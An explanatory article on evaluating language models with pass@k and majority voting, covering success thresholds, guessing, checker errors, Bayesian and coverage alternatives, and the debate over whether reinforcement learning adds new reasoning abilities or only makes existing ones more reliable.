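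The release doesn't provide a pass@k score, because the model mostly didn't make repeated attempts at the same problem. The figure of 372 out of 4,000, or about 9 percent, isn't an ordinary success rate either. The 372 include partial progress, and International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Readers need that list to estimate the model's success rate, though not to use one of the proofs.

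Many of the results had no automatic check. At release, 127 of the 372 problems had computer-checkable proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Infobae later put the share at about 42 percent of the main results. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mowshowitz notes that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend argues that the company should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first. A specialist has to check the others, which may mean reading more than 100 pages, and nobody would do that for a hundred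 attempts in the hope that one is right.

Epoch AI uses both kinds of checker in a newer test of problems that mathematicians have not solved. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), each model tries each problem four times, a program checks the answers, and a mathematician confirms any solution that the program accepts. After a model first solved one of these problems, Epoch AI repeated the test with three models. *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes them as "capable of solving the problem at least some of the time", a claim that one success is enough to support.

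Pass@k can also serve as a forecast. By October 2025, AI models had solved 165 of the 290 older FrontierMath problems, or 57 percent, at least once in more than 120 runs. The best single run had solved 29 percent. Epoch AI recommends the 29 percent figure to anyone who wants to use a model on such problems, but considers the 57 percent a better guide to what later models will do reliably. It argues that a model that sometimes has the right ideas only needs to become more consistent. However, the 57 percent combines results from several models. GPT-5 solved 46 percent at least once in its 32 runs, and only ChatGPT Agent, which unlike the others could search the web, solved 14 of the 165 problems.

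### Any chance above zero

For any p above zero, pass@k approaches 100 percent as k grows. A model with a 1 percent success rate has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 459 attempts, and a model with a 0.1 percent success rate needs 4,603 attempts to reach the same chance. With no limit on k, pass@k therefore has the same weakness as the account that equates ability with possibility, under which a hopeless darts player counts as able to hit the bullseye.

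Researchers avoid this by keeping k small, but they have not agreed on a value. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32, because more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach a right answer by accident and make it harder to tell models apart. The paper itself uses 32. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) defends pass@k as a test of whether correct reasoning exists among a model's possible outputs, but goes no higher than 8 to save computing time. A problem that a model solves in 5 percent of attempts has a 34 percent chance of counting as solved at k = 8 and an 81 percent chance at k = 32.

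A fixed k thus works like a success threshold, except that the chance of passing rises gradually with p, the model's chance of success on one attempt. The model has an even chance of passing when p is 8.3 percent for k = 8, or 2.1 percent for k = 32. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a test of agents on accounting tasks, describes pass@8 as an "indicative ceiling" on what they can do, and reports it beside pass^8, the chance that all eight attempts succeed. That ceiling applies only to eight attempts, since a ninth could still solve something new. Even a second run can raise the combined score. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 hardest problems in each of two runs, but not all the same six, so it scored 13 percent on each run and 17 percent on the two together.

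Guessing can inflate pass@k. Someone who guesses at random among four options has a 76 percent chance of being right at least once in five attempts and a 99 percent chance in 16. A high pass@16 on a multiple-choice test is therefore no evidence of ability. For this reason, *ProxyThinker* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, removed every multiple-choice question from a mathematics benchmark before calculating pass@k, which left 114 questions. Guessing hardly matters on FrontierMath, where the answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions. Many tests fall between these extremes. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has less than a 1 percent chance of finding it in eight attempts but a 63 percent chance in a thousand.

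A model can also reach the right answer through bad reasoning rather than a random guess. It may make two mistakes that cancel out, or answer 1 because problems of that form usually have that answer. A checker that tests only the final answer counts such an attempt as a success, and one success is enough to mark the problem as solved, even when k is large.

### Finding the success without a checker

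Pass@k gives the result a user would get if an all-knowing helper, which Chen and colleagues call an oracle, picked the best of the k attempts. Their example of a case without an oracle is a tool that completes code as a programmer types. The unfinished program has no tests, and 100 suggestions would overwhelm the programmer, so the tool has to choose one.

A version of Codex with further training on correct functions solved 37.7 percent of the HumanEval problems with one attempt at each. With 100 attempts at each problem, it solved 77.5 percent when the researchers used the tests to pick out a working program. It solved 44.5 percent when they instead chose the program whose tokens had the highest average log-probability according to the model. Choosing by log-probability therefore gave only about a sixth of the improvement that choosing with the tests gave.

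FrontierMath's testers have an answer key, so they can tell which of GPT-5's 32 answers to a problem is right, but a user with a new problem of the same kind has no key. Taking a majority vote among the answers helps only if the right one is common enough, and it is rare on many of the problems that make pass@32 higher than pass@1.

Another difficulty is that unit tests sometimes accept faulty programs. Suppose a model succeeds in 1 percent of attempts and the tests wrongly accept 2 percent of its failures. The tests then accept about 3 percent of all attempts, and only a third of those are correct. The measured pass@100 is 95 percent, although the true value is 63 percent. A user who makes up to 100 attempts and stops at the first program that passes the tests has only a 32 percent chance of getting a correct one. More attempts won't solve this, because only a third of the accepted programs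 will still be correct. Checkers therefore need to be more reliable when successes are rarer.

### Scoring the reasoning, the share or the uncertainty

One proposed fix is to count an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) calls this measure CoT-Pass@K, after "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The researchers introduced it to address the dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. They had a second model check each chain of thought several times and used three alternative rules for accepting the reasoning: it passed at least one check, most of them, or all of them.

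This removes many lucky answers, but the result now depends on how well the second model judges reasoning and on which of the three rules the tester applies. The formula doesn't change, so CoT-Pass@K still rises towards 100 percent as k grows for any problem on which the model has some chance of producing an attempt that passes the checks.

Another repair requires a minimum share of successes. A 2025 paper that is also called *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which the model's success probability is at least τ. If τ is 0.8, a problem counts only if the model solves it in at least 80 percent of attempts. This is a success threshold, applied separately to each problem. The paper proves that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all possible thresholds:

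pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) × Cover@τ dτ

When k is 1, pass@k gives every success threshold the same weight. As k grows, the weight moves to the lowest thresholds. At k = 16, thresholds below 10 percent have 81 percent of the weight, and at k = 100, thresholds below 5 percent have more than 99 percent. Pass@100 therefore contains almost no information about which problems a model solves reliably.

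If one model's Cover@τ is at least as high as another's at every threshold, its pass@k is at least as high for every k. Otherwise, which model ranks higher can depend on the criterion. Of the two models that average 50 percent on ten tasks, one has an even chance on each task and the other always solves the same five. The first has the higher pass@k for every k above 1, but at a threshold of 80 percent it scores zero and the second scores 50 percent. Cover@τ shows this difference, but it requires choosing τ or reporting the whole curve. When p is close to τ, it also takes many attempts to tell whether p is above or below the threshold.

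*Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes replacing pass@k with a Bayesian measure, Bayes@N. Bayesian methods start with a prior, which states how plausible each value of p is before any attempts, and update it with the results. If the prior treats all values of p as equally plausible, two successes in ten attempts give an average estimate for p of 3/12, or 0.25, and a 95 percent chance that p lies between about 0.06 and 0.52. The corresponding estimate for pass@5 is 0.71, with a range from 0.27 to 0.97, so ten attempts on a single problem still leave its pass@5 very uncertain.

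The choice of prior matters most when successes are rare. With the same prior, a model that fails all ten attempts still gets an estimate of 8 percent for p and 31 percent for pass@5. Those estimates may be reasonable for a routine programming task, but they are far too high for a famous open conjecture. *Don't Pass@k* warns that people could choose priors to exaggerate a model's performance, and asks users of the measure to state the prior and report the range as well as the estimate.

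## Does training add abilities or make them reliable?

Reinforcement learning can make a language model much more likely to solve a mathematics or programming problem on its first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at tasks they could already do. Much of the disagreement comes from judging the models by different criteria.

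The training starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no practice at getting answers right. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each one a score of 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. In GRPO, a common version of the method, the training program then calculates an "advantage" for each attempt:

advantage = (score − group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores

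The program adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

### The case against new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested several families of models before and after this kind of training. They used pass@k to find the limits of what a model can solve, not how useful it is in practice. The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained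 version at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell.

Training can raise average pass@1 and lower average pass@k for large k if it helps with some problems and hurts with others. Suppose it raises the success probability on one problem from 30 to 90 percent and lowers it on a harder problem from 1 to 0.01 percent. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. In 256 attempts, both models almost certainly solve the first problem at least once, but the chance of solving the harder one falls from 92 percent for the base model to 2.5 percent for the trained model. Average pass@256 therefore falls from 96 to 51 percent.

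Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can do. On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, the base model solved at least once nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. They also measured how well the base model predicted each token of the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems. It predicted them about as well as its own most likely solutions. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model beat its base model at every k, which they took as evidence that this training had really extended its abilities.

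Other evidence suggests that base models have more ability than their first attempts show. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), base models already check their work and go back to try another approach. The paper also cites a study that recovered much of the gain from reinforcement learning in Qwen3 just by starting the model's answers with a cue such as "Alright".

### Evidence for new abilities

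A base model might catch up at large k through lucky guesses. To exclude these, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, by Xumeng Wen and colleagues, counted an attempt as a success only if a second model also judged its reasoning correct. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, but when the reasoning had to be correct too, the trained version stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is more convincing because that competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The trained version's advantage was less clear on two easier problem sets, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

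Yue and colleagues had also checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions themselves. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard problems that a base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and for five of six hard AIME problems. Wen and colleagues checked far more attempts than this small sample, but they relied on a model with 8 billion parameters, and its verdicts on the same reasoning sometimes conflicted.

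Some researchers think the training in the early studies was too short. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained a model called ProRL for longer and on a wider range of tasks. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite ProRL as evidence that training can extend a model's abilities, because it did well on letter puzzles that its base model was poor at. But Wen and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

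Sun and colleagues tested this more directly with puzzles adapted from a 2010 computer game. The model had to write a program that accepts coloured tapes containing a certain pattern. The researchers had invented the programming language, so the base model could not have seen a solution before. Its pass@128 on 100 test problems was zero. If it made 128 attempts at each problem, it failed 12,800 times, which suggests an average success probability below about 0.02 percent. After training, the model solved every problem.

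To get this result, the researchers first gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed, because under pass-or-fail scoring every attempt failed and the model had nothing to learn from. They later switched to pass-or-fail scores. The model still solved less than 1 percent of the problems for about 450 more training steps, and then its success rate rose suddenly. In other experiments, trained models did better on harder versions of familiar tasks and on combinations of them, but still struggled with tasks that required a different kind of solution.

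Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found another way to deal with groups in which every attempt fails. They used 256 attempts per problem to find problems that a model solved rarely or never. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 such problems, then used reinforcement learning on a larger set. Across five models, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

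The base models failed to solve 538 test problems in 256 attempts, counting each model's failures separately. After training, the models solved 226 of these, but 350 problems were still unsolved in total, so the models must have lost about 38 that they had solved before. Some of the changes in both directions are probably luck, since a model with a very low chance of solving a problem may solve it in one set of 256 attempts and not in the next. The method also uses solutions from a stronger model, and Yue and colleagues had already found that training on such solutions could extend a model's abilities.

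*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that making a model more reliable can itself create an ability. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem in 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent, of attempts. At 70 percent per step, it solves the problem in 17 percent of attempts. The paper calls a task infeasible for a model if the model's success probability is below about 2.3 percent, the highest rate that is plausible after 128 failures in a row. It calls a task feasible at 12.5 percent or above, an average of at least one success in eight attempts, and transitional between those thresholds.

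To test the idea, the researchers trained models only on single steps in four invented systems of algebra, then gave them problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that the base models had never solved in 128 attempts, 22.6 percent became feasible, with an average success rate of about 60 percent. Some Llama and Gemma models also got worse at single steps they had previously done well. Someone who judges ability by pass@k could still reply that the base models had the ability all along. A model with a 0.24 percent chance of success per attempt has a 27 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts and a 91 percent chance in 1,000.

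### Crossings that depend on the token limit

Both sides had mostly accepted that the curves for base and trained models really cross. Yang (2026) tested this statistically in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real*. The estimates for neighbouring values of k come from the same attempts, so if luck puts the base model ahead at k = 100, it will probably be ahead at k = 101 too. The base model can therefore appear to lead over a wide range of k by chance. Yang counted a crossing as supported only if the trained model was clearly ahead at one value of k and clearly behind at a larger one, judged by a 95 percent confidence band for the whole curve.

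Yang first tested nine publicly available trained models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per attempt. Yue and colleagues had used four of them. In all four cases, the base model overtook the trained one between k = 25 and k = 74, but the crossing had statistical support for only one of the nine models, which had 7 billion parameters. That model was clearly behind its base model only from k = 114, and the support disappeared when Yang corrected for having tested several models.

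The other crossings may still be real, because the tests could easily have missed small losses. With 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each, Yang's test had only about a 21 percent chance of detecting a loss as small as the one estimated for ProRL. Raising that chance to 80 percent would take about 8,000 problems. More attempts at the same problems would help much less, because the loss depends on a small share of problems, and a small set may contain too few of them.

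The token limit had a large effect on the results. Base models often write longer solutions than trained ones, and an attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer counts as a failure. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same 1,000 problems with three different limits:

| Token limit | Base model's attempts cut off | DeepScaleR's attempts cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at k = 1 | Crossing |
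|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | 19.1 points | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | 8.3 points | Visible but not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | 7.6 points | Supported |

DeepScaleR's lead at 8,000 tokens shrank by more than half when both models had a higher token limit. On programming problems, a tight limit hurt the trained models more than their base model. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL beat the base model at k = 1, and there was no good evidence that they did worse at larger k. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, both did worse than the base model at every k up to 64. That limit cut off 61 to 82 percent of their attempts, compared with 50 percent of the base model's.

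Pass@k therefore measures the chance of success within k attempts of a certain maximum length, and can rank the same two models differently when that length changes. A tight token limit may also explain why Cai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved none of the 2024 AIME problems on its first attempt and only 16.7 percent of them in 256 attempts. Those scores are surprisingly low for a model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge solutions to problems of this kind.

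For a cleaner comparison, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems, removed any that overlapped with DeepScaleR's training data, and gave each model 128 attempts of up to 32,000 tokens. The table shows how far each trained model was ahead of its base model (+) or behind it (−), in percentage points:

| Trained model | Parameters | k = 1 | k = 128 | Supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 1.5 billion | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes, between k = 11 and 61 |
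| ProRL | 1.5 billion | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes, between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason | 7 billion | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1 | 7 billion | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Crossings therefore occur in some models, but they are not a general result of this kind of training. The larger models might do better because of their size, but the four models were also trained differently.

### Problems that training makes worse

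Training can affect two problems differently even if they were equally difficult for the base model. In Yang's data, the base model solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never. When Yang split ProRL's attempts into two halves, it solved the first problem 53 times in one half and 52 in the other, so the difference was not due to luck in sampling.

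DeepScaleR and ProRL each failed every time on 33 problems (3.1 percent of the total) that their base model had solved at least once. Yang calls these problems "locked". They made up about 2 to 3 percent of the total in all the pairs of models with a visible crossing that Yang examined in this way. The scores at k = 128 imply that DeepScaleR also solved about 12 problems that its base model never had, and ProRL about 11. Without the locked problems, both trained models would be ahead at k = 128, partly because removing every problem that only the base model solved must leave the trained model level or ahead. It is more informative that so few problems caused the loss, while the average success probability rose at almost every level of difficulty.

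Some problems probably look locked only because of bad luck. A model with a 1 in 128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 37 percent chance of failing 128 times in a row. But luck doesn't explain all of the locked problems. In the earlier test with 16,000 tokens, ProRL never solved 13 of its 22 locked problems, even in 4,352 attempts.

The trained models also tended to repeat the same mistake. On the locked competition problems, they nearly always finished with an answer, and 51 to 58 percent of attempts gave the most common wrong answer to the problem, compared with 32 percent on other problems of similar difficulty. On one probability problem, DeepScaleR or ProRL answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts, although the correct answer was 179/250. The model's reasoning reached the step that leads to the correct answer, then expressed doubt about it and returned to 89/125. Yang also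 gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution to each of nine locked problems to continue. It never succeeded with the first 128 tokens, and succeeded only 17 percent of the time with the first 4,096, which was nearly the whole solution.

Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, explains such losses mathematically. Suppose a model chooses among several strategies, and training changes how often it uses each one. The probabilities must add up to 1, so using one strategy more means using another less. If every strategy is the only one that works on some problem, then any change that raises pass@1 must make the model worse at some other problem. The base model is certain to overtake the trained model at large k only if the trained model gets worse at the hardest problems the base model could solve. This is a proof about a simplified model of training, and it doesn't apply if one strategy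 is at least as good as the others on every problem.

Yang also trained five versions of a small mathematics model and tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at the hardest ones. The four versions trained with reinforcement learning for 100 updates all fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and stayed behind. By k = 4,096 they trailed by 10 to 17 problems, although the crossing was statistically supported for only one of them. The fifth version, trained on worked solutions, was ahead of the base model at every k, and by 24 problems at k = 4,096. The base model gave an average of 18 different answers to a problem, compared with about four after reinforcement learning and nine after training on worked solutions.

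### What each side means by "can"

Whether training adds an ability or removes one can depend entirely on the criterion. For the two AIME problems that the base model solved 14 times each:

| Criterion | Base model can solve | ProRL can solve |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% of attempts succeed | Neither | One |
| At least 10% of attempts succeed | Both | One |
| At least one of 128 attempts succeeds | Both | One |

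Training added an ability by the 50 percent threshold and removed one by the other two criteria.

Yue and colleagues' conclusion holds only if one success in a hundred or a thousand attempts counts as "can". It also requires a limit on k, because without one a model would count as able to do almost everything both before and after training. The researchers accept that even random tokens would produce a correct solution if k were astronomically large, but argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible. This criterion sets a very low success threshold. At k = 1,024, a model with only a 0.07 percent chance of success per attempt has an even chance of passing.

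*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* reaches the opposite conclusion, that training adds abilities, when it requires a success probability of 12.5 percent. Wen and colleagues reach it by requiring correct reasoning. Both results are compatible with the finding that base models often find more right answers at large k. Papers by Sun and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues present a stronger challenge because they use pass@k itself and still find gains at k = 128 and 256, though they needed partial credit or a stronger model's solutions to get them. These gains are evidence against a fixed limit on what training can achieve, but they are consistent with the claim that pass-or-fail scores alone rarely teach a model to solve problems it always fails.

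The data support the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes models more reliable, and that it sometimes makes them stop solving a few problems they used to solve occasionally. They don't support a general rule that base models solve more problems than trained models at large k. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics and programming problems and from models with at most 32 billion parameters. Yang notes that it is still an open question whether base models also overtake trained ones as k grows when the models are agents that use tools over many steps.

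## Taking the most common answer

A majority vote turns many attempts into a single answer without a checker. A program reads the final answer from each of the k attempts, and the system returns the most common one. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method for language models in 2022 and called it self-consistency. They argued that different correct lines of reasoning can lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 attempts raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 56.5 to 74.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Developers report such scores as cons@k or maj@k.

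The score can depend on how testers handle ties and attempts with no readable answer. They often drop the unreadable attempts, so a model that runs out of tokens in half of its attempts can still get the problem right if the most common answer among the rest is correct. Majority vote also lacks the simple formula that pass@k has for estimating the score from a larger number of attempts. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) estimated the majority-vote score by collecting 128 answers to each problem, drawing k of them at random 500 times, and counting how often the most common answer was right.

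### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", and the model gives the right one with probability p. If k is odd and the attempts are independent, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(k, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(k−j), summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

Each term is the chance that exactly j votes are right. With five votes and p = 0.6, the terms for three, four and five right votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 0.68. With p = 0.4, the sum is 0.32, so voting is less accurate than a single answer.

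| Success probability p | 1 vote | 5 votes | 25 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 52% | 54% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 85% | 98% |

The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785, in a work on the decisions of juries and assemblies. If jurors judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict, and its chance of doing so approaches certainty as it grows. If each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, a larger jury is less likely to reach the right verdict.

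With two possible answers, a very large vote therefore works like a success threshold of 50 percent. This value follows from the voting rule, so nobody has to choose it. But the threshold is sharp only when the number of votes is very large. A model with p = 0.51 would need nearly 6,800 votes for the majority answer to be right 95 percent of the time.

When a test has some questions above the threshold and some below, its average score can rise and then fall as the number of votes grows. Suppose p is 0.8 on 60 percent of the questions and 0.3 on the rest. The average is 60 percent with one vote, 63 percent with five and 61 percent with 25, and it approaches 60 percent again with more votes. The first few added votes raise the score on the easier questions more than they lower it on the harder ones, but the score on the easier questions soon nears 100 percent while the score on the harder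 ones keeps falling. *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?* (Liu, 2026) proves that the average can even change direction infinitely many times. It also cites a case from 2024 in which GPT-3.5's score on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell as the number of votes grew.

### Many possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, as most do, the right one can win with far less than half the votes. Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2025), in *Best-of-∞*, give the example of a model that answers a problem with 111 in 40 percent of attempts, 1 in 25 percent, 2 in 20 percent and 702 in 15 percent. If 111 is right, a single attempt succeeds 40 percent of the time, taking the most common of five answers succeeds about 50 percent of the time, and taking the most common of a hundred succeeds about 97 percent of the time. If 1 is right, taking the most common of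 a hundred answers succeeds only about 3 percent of the time.

The reason is the law of large numbers. As the votes accumulate, each answer's share of them approaches the probability that the model gives that answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses this to prove that the chance of the right answer beating a given wrong one approaches 1 if the model gives the right answer more often, 0 if it gives the wrong one more often, and one half if the two are equally common. A large vote thus succeeds when

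p > the probability of the most common wrong answer

This is also a success threshold, but it varies from question to question. If p is above 50 percent, no wrong answer can be more common, and a large vote is sure to succeed. If a question has C possible answers and p is below 1/C, at least one wrong answer must be more common than the right one, and a large vote is sure to fail. Between these values, the result depends on how the model's mistakes are distributed. On a four-option question with p at 30 percent, a large vote succeeds if the mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, at about 23 percent each, and fails if one of them comes up more than 30 percent of the time. On an AIME problem, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the right answer could in principle win even if p is only 2 percent.

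The number of votes needed depends on the gap between the two leading answers. If the right answer has a probability of 33 percent and the most common wrong answer has a probability of 32 percent, it takes more than 17,000 votes for the right one to finish ahead 95 percent of the time.

Pass@k has no such threshold. Random guessing inflates pass@k but doesn't improve a majority vote. A model that guesses evenly among four options still has a 25 percent chance of being right, whatever the number of votes. The two criteria can also favour different configurations. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out that using a variety of prompts helps pass@k if it gives the right answer any chance, but helps a large vote only if it makes the right answer the most common one. It can hurt the vote if it makes another answer more common.

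### Questions that voting makes worse

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting hurts on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics with four options each. Two small models answered every question 64 times at a temperature of 0.7. Bahuguna compared the accuracy of a 64-vote majority on each question with that of a single answer:

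| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, one answer | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average accuracy, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Largest loss on one question | 47 points | 46 points |
| Largest gain on one question | 66 points | 70 points |

Voting lowered accuracy on most of the questions but raised the average, because a question can lose only as much accuracy as it had. If the model is right in 5 percent of attempts at a question, voting can lower its accuracy there by at most 5 points. If it is right in 35 percent of attempts and the right answer is the most common, voting can raise its accuracy by 65 points. Some of the questions that voting made worse were therefore ones the model already got wrong nearly every time. The percentages also depend on how hard the test is for the model. Llama's single-answer score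 was barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing, and both models are small, old and not trained to reason at length.

Bahuguna then tried to predict which questions voting would help. With the best number of votes for each question, Qwen would have scored 48.6 percent, although the true ceiling is probably a few points lower because the same answers were used both to choose that number and to calculate the score. A practical rule accepted the most common of the first eight answers if at least three quarters of them agreed, and otherwise took all 64 votes. It scored 36.8 percent, almost the same as always taking 64 votes. High agreement was a poor sign of correctness. When at least three quarters of Llama's answers to a question agreed, the most common one was right only 29 percent of the time.

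### Voting with reasoning models

On many tests, voting corrects fewer answers for larger models that reason at length before answering, but it also turns fewer right answers wrong. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026), eight models each answered 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test five times. Five large models from 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored about 97 percent without voting, and voting added 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. A model with 7 billion parameters gained 3.9 points, with voting correcting 98 of its answers and turning 58 right answers wrong.

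Ku concludes that large models repeat the same errors, so a majority vote can't correct them. GPT-5's results don't fit this well. Its first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and the vote corrected 18 of them without making any right answers wrong. The gain was small because GPT-5 made few errors to begin with.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without it. The parameters stayed the same, and each model answered every question eight times in both modes. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question, picked at random, are identical. If n answers to a question are wrong and n_a of them give the particular answer a, this chance is

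Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers a

Reasoning made wrong answers agree more often in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests. For the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems, the rate of agreement rose from 38 to 51 percent. Wrong answers that agree are harder to outvote, which should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average, and these are nearly the only questions on which a vote can go wrong. On the mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the errors both with and without reasoning.

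Choosing differently among a model's existing answers cannot fix some of the errors that remain. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics questions. A 16-vote majority was right 78.4 percent of the time, and at least one of the 16 answers was right 87.7 percent of the time. The right answer was present but outvoted in 43 percent of the failed votes, and absent in the other 57 percent. Outvoted right answers are hard to identify without a checker. Althoubi tried giving more weight to answers that seemed more confident, for example because the model assigned their tokens higher probabilities. None of 280 combinations of method, test and model was significantly better than a plain vote.

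### Why wrong answers agree

Condorcet's theorem assumes independent jurors, but even independent attempts can agree on a wrong answer. They all come from the same model, so they can share its most common mistake, as they did on the probability problem in Yang's tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes a problem about the interference of sodium light on which all four of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts used a wavelength that the question explicitly excluded. More attempts would probably have repeated the error.

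Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tested how much of the agreement in failed votes can be explained by a model giving some wrong answers more often than others. They used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it gives each wrong answer to a question. They then simulated independent votes with those frequencies and compared their agreement with that of the votes in another run. For models in the GPT-4.1 family, the simulation reproduced 81 to 93 percent of the agreement in failed votes on GPQA, and 59 to 78 percent on AIME. For five open models, it reproduced practically all of it on both tests.

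The difference may come from how the GPT-4.1 answers were collected. They are from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), in which 53 participants in a graduate course collected 265,000 answers using prompts they wrote themselves. The open models' answers all came from a single prompt. If a prompt changes which mistake the model makes most often, the answers within one run would agree more than we would expect from the other runs.

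Agreement can also be misleading. In Ding's study, when at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48 percent of the time. Some of the agreement was unrelated to the content of the options. When Ding shuffled their order, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50 to 29 percent on 48 questions, although the small sample makes the size of the drop uncertain. Both models tended to avoid option D, regardless of its content. The answer key may also have been wrong for a few questions, so a unanimous answer marked wrong could be correct.

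Newer models are right more often when their answers are consistent, but many of their errors are consistent too. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from finance exams and company reports, each in an original version and three altered ones, with changes such as different wording or a different order of options. When a model's answers were highly consistent, it was wrong about 6 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when they were not. But most answers were highly consistent, so that group still contained 60 percent of all errors. In nearly half of all errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. The study altered the questions rather than repeating them, so it doesn't directly measure how often a majority vote would fail.

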